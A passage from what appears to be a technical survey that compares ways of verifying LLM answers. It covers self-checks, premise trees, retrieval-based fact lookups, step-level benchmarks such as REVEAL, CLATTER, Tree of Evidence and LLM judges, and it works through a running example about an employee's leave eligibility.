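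DeepSeek's biggest improvement came from turning on thinking. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 71.2% with BiVerify and no thinking, but 88.8% with thinking and no check, and adding BiVerify to thinking did not raise the score. GPT-5.4 mini did better with BiVerify (70.6%) than with thinking alone (50.6%). DeepSeek was set to think at high effort and GPT at low effort, which may explain the difference. Some of BiVerify's gain on models without thinking may come from giving them more room to work on the problem.

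### Finding where the reasoning went wrong

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the leading models of the time struggled to find even clear-cut mistakes in written reasoning. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its performance improved on all five reasoning tasks. A small classifier trained on other kinds of problems also located mistakes better than a prompted large model did. These findings favored step-by-step checks, as did PARC's gains with other models of that period.

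Models have since become better at improving their own work. Self-Refine doesn't tell the model where its mistake is, yet it raised accuracy in five of Zou and colleagues' seven settings. It lowered accuracy in one, where 88.8% of the original solutions were already correct. These figures measure final answers, so they can't show whether a model found its mistake or just solved the problem again.

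Weak models still have trouble judging their own answers. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models that solved each math problem four times. When the answers differed, a checker chose among them. Compared with taking the most common answer, using a stronger model as the checker raised accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points on three sets of problems, while having each small model check its own solutions with the same prompt lowered accuracy by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points.

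They explain this with a condition for overruling a vote. Let L be how many times more likely the checker is to approve a right solution than a wrong one. Overruling the majority makes sense only if

L > (odds that the majority answer is right) / (odds that the minority answer is right).

Suppose answers with three votes are right 80% of the time and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time. Their odds of being right are 4 and 0.25, so L must be above 16 for the checker's approval to justify choosing the one-vote answer. The small models approved their own solutions about ten times as often as the stronger checker approved them. A checker that approves nearly everything has an L close to 1, so its approval isn't a good reason to overrule the vote.

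### Same model, equal computation

No published experiment appears to have compared a full premise tree with a single-pass check using the same model and amount of computation. Zou and colleagues gave each method the same maximum number of rounds, but one round of BiVerify can involve several calls to models and tools. Three other experiments come closer to this comparison.

Agrawal and colleagues compared structured and free-form checking using the same checker, candidate solutions and budget. In the structured version, the checker had to quote each fact that a solution relied on, list the conditions its method required, and mark whether each one held. In the free-form version, the checker reasoned without a required format and then chose a solution. Free-form checking was more accurate by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points on the three sets of problems. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that free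 reasoning gave this version an advantage. The structured check was also a single reply, not a tree with a separate test for each premise.

PremiseCheck tests premises separately, but from a flat list. With GPT-5.5 both writing and checking the premises, its AUROC on language-processing papers was 62.7, compared with 63.2 for GPT-5.5 judging whole comments. With this model, using premises cost 3.1 times as much without improving accuracy.

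Using premises instead of whole comments helped much more when the checker was a cheap model. Jev is a "decision model" that returns the probability that a statement is true of a document, without writing any text. It scored 49.9 when checking whole comments and 63.0 when checking premises written by GPT-5.5. The combination of GPT-5.5 and Jev cost about half as much as using GPT-5.5 on whole comments.

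Song and colleagues tested a version of PremiseCheck that asks 16 differently worded questions about each premise. Among the 5% of comments it rated most suspicious, which a person would check first, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection. GPT-5.5's top 5% was little better than random, although its AUROC was similar. PremiseCheck also names the premise that seems false, so a person can look up one statement instead of rereading the whole paper.

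King and colleagues, who used trees to judge whether AI agents had completed their tasks, also compared the tree with two other ways of questioning the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B. In the first, they asked the model for ten true-or-false verdicts, each with reasoning, and used the share of "true" verdicts as the confidence score. In the second, they asked for one score but told the model to break the task into sub-claims as it reasoned.

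| | AUROC, software / office / long tasks | Calibration error, same order |
|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 66 / 60 / 65 | 0.18 / 0.49 / 0.41 |
| One question, with sub-claims in the reasoning | 66 / 62 / 63 | 0.18 / 0.46 / 0.38 |
| Ten sampled verdicts | 54 / 62 / 60 | 0.24 / 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Tree | 57 / 62 / 65 | 0.09 / 0.13 / 0.11 |

The tree was no better at separating successes from failures than a single question that mentioned sub-claims. Its better calibration doesn't seem to come from extra computation. On the software tasks, King and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the single questions until they cost more than the tree's 4 to 7 cents per task, and the scores from those questions were still much less accurate as probabilities than the tree's.

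*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a human reviewer who can spend a fixed amount of effort on one large check or several small ones. Suppose a small check passes a false claim at most half the time and a true claim 99% of the time, whatever happened in earlier checks. Then a false claim passes all five of five such checks at most about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), and a true claim does so about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). Adding a check catches more false claims, but it also gives true claims another chance to fail and leaves less effort for the other checks. In theory, splitting helps only if the small checks are easier than the large one by enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

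The contrast between GPT-5.5 and Jev fits that condition. GPT-5.5 could judge whole comments about as well as it could through premises, while Jev could judge them only once the premises were explicit. A premise tree may therefore help a weak checker more than a strong one. However, the calculation for five checks assumes that each has a fair chance of exposing a false claim. In the Dana tree, only the check on Dana's hours can expose the problem, and passing the other two gives no evidence about it.

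A fair test would give the single-pass check the tree's whole budget. At the Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, the 58 cents spent on the Dana search would pay for 16 separate self-checks, or for one with about 14,000 tokens of reasoning. The test should include answers that depend on an unstated premise, and it should score whether each method rejects the answer and whether it identifies that premise.

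## Compared with looking each claim up

A single-pass self-check can use only the prompt and the model's memory, however long the model reasons. A retrieval-based check adds evidence from outside the model. It usually judges each claim separately and reports the share of claims that the evidence supports.

### How a lookup works

Much of this work follows two systems. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks claims against Wikipedia. *IUQ* (2026) describes a version in which a program fetches the article on the topic, splits it into passages and finds those closest in meaning to each claim. GPT-4o then labels the claim correct or incorrect. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, searches the web instead, so the topic doesn't need its own Wikipedia article. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE uses a language model to split the answer into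 individual facts, write search queries for each one and judge the results.

Each claim has to make sense on its own before anyone can search for it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a five-step prompt for this. The model splits each sentence, replaces pronouns and partial names, restores missing times, causes and comparisons, adds context such as presuppositions, and checks that the result is concrete enough to verify.

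*FactCorrector* (2026) sets out the usual scores. If an answer contains n claims and the source supports S of them, then

precision = S / n

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

where K is the number of supported facts that the evaluator wants from a full answer. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. Without the recall term, a model could score 100% by stating one safe fact.

Several later systems try to reduce the work of checking. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains Llama 3.1 8B to extract and judge all the claims in about one pass, using evidence collected beforehand. Its verdicts closely match those of VeriScore, a slower method. GPT-4o, given three examples, was about 50% less accurate at the same job, cost roughly $300 for the evaluation, and found no checkable claims in 29% of cases. Accuracy here means agreement with VeriScore, so VeriFastScore can score well while repeating VeriScore's mistakes.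 FaStFact saves searches by first using the model's confidence to settle some claims. For those claims, confidence replaces evidence, which was also Entailer's weakness.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports the strongest figures for accuracy against human labels. Its checker is an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b that searches Wikipedia through a free interface. On 500 human-labeled statements, it had a precision of 92% and a recall of 91%. It gives the same label to statements that Wikipedia refutes and statements that Wikipedia doesn't mention, so a reader can't tell whether a statement with that label is false or just missing from Wikipedia.

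The best cost estimate comes from a different system. *VEX-Bench* (2026) has an agent fact-check machine-written articles, with searches at 2.5 cents each and tokens at Claude Sonnet 4.6 prices. Two of the models wrote articles for about 0.1 cents each, and checking one of those articles cost over 20 cents. Across all the articles, searches made up about two thirds of the cost on average. At Anthropic's listed price of one cent per search, a 20-cent check with that split would cost about 12 cents, more than half of it for tokens.

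### Where one lookup is enough

A lookup checks each claim separately, with no chain of inferences, so one wrong verdict changes the result by only one claim. If a checker gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, it misjudges half a claim on average in a ten-claim answer. At the same error rate, rejecting an answer whenever any step fails would reject about 40% of sound ten-step answers. This comparison favors the lookup, though, because finding the share of claims that are supported is easier than determining whether the answer is right.

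For an isolated fact, the two questions are the same. BTProp needed three alternative dates to cast doubt on the false date of Adiele Afigbo's death, when one reliable obituary would have shown it was false. Expanding the date into premises wouldn't help, because a premise such as "Afigbo was still alive the day before" is harder to find in a document than the date itself. At the prices used earlier, one search and one source check cost less than 5 cents, while even a two-level tree with four premises per statement costs 94 cents.

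### What the supported share misses

The Dana answer makes three claims: full-time staff qualify after 12 months' service, Dana has 14 months' service, and Dana qualifies for 16 weeks. The first two are facts the assistant quoted, and both pass a lookup. A lenient checker also accepts the conclusion and scores the answer as 100% supported. A strict checker finds no document that states the conclusion and scores the answer as 67% supported. The 67% score doesn't show that the unsupported claim is the only one the user asked about.

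The score is also easy to raise. Suppose the assistant adds eight true sentences from the handbook on topics such as parking and sick pay. Dana's hours are still unknown, but under the strict check, precision rises from 2/3 to 10/11 (91%) and, with K = 10, F1@K rises from 31% to 95%.

Once the checker has extracted the three claims, looking them up takes three calls, the same number as checking the assistant's written reasoning. The two methods differ only in how they check the third claim, that Dana qualifies. The lookup searches for a document stating it, while the reasoning check tests whether the other two claims imply it.

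A lookup could catch the problem if its extraction step listed the answer's presuppositions as well as its stated claims. The five-step prompt asks the model to add presuppositions, and the assistant's answer presupposes that Dana works full time. If the extractor listed that as a claim, the search would find no source for it. But an extractor that lists presuppositions is already building the first level of a premise tree.

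### Separate scores for facts and inferences

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a benchmark that scores factual steps and inferences separately. Three language models, all now old, answered 704 questions step by step, producing 1,002 answers with 3,360 steps in total. Annotators marked whether each step introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both. They compared the factual steps with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and judged the inferences assuming the facts were right.

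An example shows why that assumption is useful. A model writes that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference from it is correct. The Dana answer has the opposite fault, yet both answers could get the same score if each were given only one.

In REVEAL, 77% of the answers had at least one factual step without full support, while 18.5% had a faulty inference. For these models, a lookup would therefore have flagged far more answers than a logic check, but many of those flags would have been wrong. Of the 40 unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues examined, 21 were true. The search had returned irrelevant passages for only 7 of the 40. For 13, it had found relevant passages, but confirming the step took further reasoning or background knowledge, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga.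 These counts don't support Jacovi and colleagues' claim that poor retrieval explains roughly half of the unsupported cases.

The next table shows automatic checkers' macro-F1 scores. The first two columns are for factual steps and the last is for inferences.

| Checker | Supported or not | Supported, contradicted or neither | Inference correct or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment model | 88.4% | 55.0% | 47.3% |
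| PaLM 2 | 85.9% | 70.7% | 77.6% |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1% | 66.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3 | 81.4% | 51.3% | 59.4% |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2% | 50.4% | 59.4% |

The T5 model was the best at deciding whether a passage supported a fact but the worst at judging inferences. About 80% of the inferences were correct, so a checker that approved all of them would have scored 44%, only 3 points below T5. A developer who chose the checker with the best score on facts would have picked the one least able to find the fault in the Dana answer.

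Jacovi and colleagues also compared judging the whole answer at once with checking each step separately and combining the results. Checking each step scored higher with all four models they tried, for example 76.4% against 61.9% with PaLM 2 and 71.9% against 35.6% with GPT-3. Part of the gain probably comes from the test set, where about 80% of the answers contained an error. This favors any method that rejects an answer when one step fails. Rejecting every answer would have scored 44%, higher than three of the four models scored when judging the whole answer at once.

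The labels are less certain than a reader might assume from the scores. Annotators disagreed so much about 18% of the answers that Jacovi and colleagues moved those answers to a separate collection. A checker would face such answers in practice, so it would probably do worse there than on REVEAL.

### CLATTER: evidence for each part of a claim

Some methods combine a lookup with a little structure. Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, give a model instructions for judging whether a source supports a claim. The model works through three stages in one reply:

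1. It splits the claim into sub-claims that together mean the same as the original.
2. For each sub-claim, it looks for a passage in the source that supports or contradicts it, and marks the sub-claim "neutral" if there is none.
3. It accepts the claim only if the source supports every sub-claim.

The tests of CLATTER covered eight models and three sets of machine-written statements: claims with cited sources, answers to questions, and summaries of interviews. CLATTER's instructions raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.8 points over asking for a verdict without them. The gain ranged from 1.0 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 5.7 for QwQ-32B-Preview. The other four models, which lack built-in reasoning, gained about 1.9 points on average, and all four did worse on the summaries.

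Eliav and colleagues added the stages one at a time, on 100 examples from each dataset, to find out which ones mattered. The last column is the mean of the other three.

| Instructions | Cited claims | Answers | Summaries | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 82.6% | 68.8% | 74.1% |
| Split the claim | 71.1% | 80.5% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Also separate "contradicted" from "neutral" | 73.1% | 79.5% | 72.3% | 75.0% |
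| Also find evidence for each part | 74.5% | 83.1% | 71.6% | 76.4% |

The gain came from the two instructions that tell the model to go back to the source. Splitting the claim didn't help by itself, which fits Akhter and colleagues' finding that splitting worked best when each part had its own evidence. The result also fits a small manual review, in which two of the reasoning models found the right evidence, or correctly found none, for about 70% of sub-claims without the instructions and about 97% with them.

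CLATTER uses "significantly more tokens", though Eliav and colleagues don't give a number. Its larger limitation for the leave question is that its sub-claims are parts of what a claim says, not premises the claim depends on. "Dana works full time" isn't part of "Dana qualifies for 16 weeks", so a model could follow every instruction without writing that premise down.

### ToE: expanding a claim when the evidence is weak

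Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToE*, come closer to a premise tree. ToE, short for Tree of Evidence, checks news claims by searching first and splitting a claim further where the search leaves doubt. It keeps a queue of claims, which at the start contains only the original one, and repeats these steps:

1. It takes the claim with the highest priority, which depends on the claim's importance and on how uncertain its parent is.
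2. A small trained network decides where to search. It can choose the general web, Wikipedia, arXiv, fact-checking sites, social media or Reddit, look specifically for counter-evidence, or stop.
3. A language model extracts relevant statements from each document and labels the document as supporting, refuting or neutral.
4. A second network gives the claim two scores from 0 to 1, one for how likely it is to be true and one for how reliable the evidence is.
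5. If reliability is below 0.7, a language model splits the claim into two to four sub-claims, gives each one a weight and adds them to the queue. ToE always splits the original claim, however good the evidence.
6. A third network combines the scores up the tree, and ToE drops the remaining sub-claims of any branch that it has already settled.

The search ends when the original claim's reliability is above 0.7 and its truth score is below 0.3 or above 0.7. It also ends if a reliable score has stopped changing, if the queue is empty, or after 20 rounds. A final truth score above 0.6 means "true", one below 0.4 means "false", and anything in between means "uncertain".

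Wang and colleagues compared ToE with seven other methods, using DeepSeek-V3.2 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b. STEEL searches the web repeatedly but builds no tree. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the seven. Each cell gives accuracy with DeepSeek, then with gpt-oss.

| Dataset | Direct question | STEEL | Best alternative | ToE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR (politics) | 38% / 24% | 46% / 20% | 50% / 60% | 62% / 68% |
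| PolitiFact (politics) | 32% / 40% | 60% / 38% | 68% / 64% | 72% / 62% |
| Check-COVID (health) | 28% / 26% | 40% / 46% | 56% / 52% | 60% / 48% |
| AdvFact (planted falsehoods) | 16% / 8% | 16% / 14% | 40% / 52% | 64% / 54% |

ToE came first in six of the eight comparisons. The abstract reports improvements of 4 to 24 points over competitive methods, which matches the DeepSeek results. With gpt-oss, ToE ranged from 4 points worse to 8 points better. Each test used 50 claims, so 4 points is two claims. Every claim in AdvFact is false, so a checker that called everything false would score 100% on it.

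A more serious problem is that ToE can search PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that supplied the claims and verdicts for two of the datasets. Wang and colleagues don't describe any filter to keep those verdicts out. In a separate test on 30 claims, removing Wikipedia and the fact-checking sites cut accuracy from 80% to 57%, the largest drop from removing any group of sources. Some of ToE's lead may therefore come from finding the published verdicts. Wang and colleagues also didn't test ToE's search without the tree, so we can't tell how much the tree contributes.

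They don't report token counts or dollar costs. In the worst case, ToE handles 20 claims with ten documents each and makes at least two model calls per document. That is at least 400 calls, not counting the splitting and the search queries.

ToE's way of combining scores would also suit the Dana answer badly. Before its third network has learned to do the job, ToE averages the sub-claims' truth scores v, weighting each by its importance w and its reliability r:

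v(claim) = Σ wᵢrᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢrᵢ.

Suppose the handbook rule and Dana's length of service each have a truth score of 0.95 and a reliability of 0.9. "Dana works full time" has no evidence, so it gets 0.5 and 0.1. With equal weights, the answer scores (0.855 + 0.855 + 0.05) / 1.9 ≈ 0.93, and ToE would label it true. A premise with less evidence counts less, which is reasonable for scattered evidence about a news story but wrong when the conclusion needs every premise. The trained network may behave differently, but it learns partly by imitating this scoring rule.

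### How labels change the ranking

Comparisons between checkers also depend on who labeled the answers and by what standard. Valjakka and colleagues tested the faithfulness and factual-correctness prompts described earlier with seven judges, on 900 answers by three models. They measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two human annotators reached 0.81 on a subset. In the table, the first figure is for the faithfulness prompt and the second for the factual-correctness prompt.

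| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 ranked last of these four judges on every set of answers, behind the much smaller GPT-5 nano. Under the factual prompt, it came first on Llama's answers, second on Gemma's and third on Mistral's. Someone choosing a judge from the faithfulness results would have rejected one of the best judges under the factual prompt.

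Whether the prompt used a factual or a faithfulness definition mattered more than how detailed it was. With GPT-5 mini, the short and detailed factual prompts scored 0.71 and 0.74, while the short and detailed faithfulness prompts scored 0.41 and 0.31. In another test, Valjakka and colleagues took 138 answers that people had judged correct and cut everything but the core answer. The share that GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged under the faithfulness prompt fell from 53% to 23%. Much of what it had flagged was true extra detail.

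These results change the ranking of judges, but Valjakka and colleagues didn't test how much the labels would change the ranking of hallucination detectors, which are often evaluated using such judges' labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives some indication. It switched from labels based on word overlap to a language model's judgments of factual accuracy, and every detector's score fell steeply. It also found that simple signals such as the length of the answer could match complex detectors.

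The choice of labels could easily decide whether lookups or premise trees score better. For example, the statement "Dana has at least 12 months' service" is true but appears in no document. A strict lookup flags it, which counts as correct if the labels require a stated source. A premise tree derives it from the 14 months in the question, which counts as correct if the labels are for factual correctness. Labels are also less certain for long answers. The three judges that agreed best with the human annotator differed from that annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers, but on 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones.

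### Which check suits which answer

| Kind of answer | Check that the evidence favors | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact, such as a date | One lookup in a suitable source | Good. A Wikipedia checker reached about 92% precision and 91% recall against human labels. |
| Summary of a document | A lookup for each claim, with a quoted passage for each part | Moderate. CLATTER helped all four reasoning models on summaries but none of the other four models. |
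| Policy decision, such as Dana's leave | A premise tree, with a lookup for each leaf and a test of each step | Mostly argument. ARES detected missing rules far better than a judge of the whole chain, but in artificial proofs. |
| Multi-step argument | Separate checks of the facts and the inferences | Mixed. Separate checks won clearly on REVEAL with old models, while GPT-5.5 did as well judging whole comments as judging premises. |
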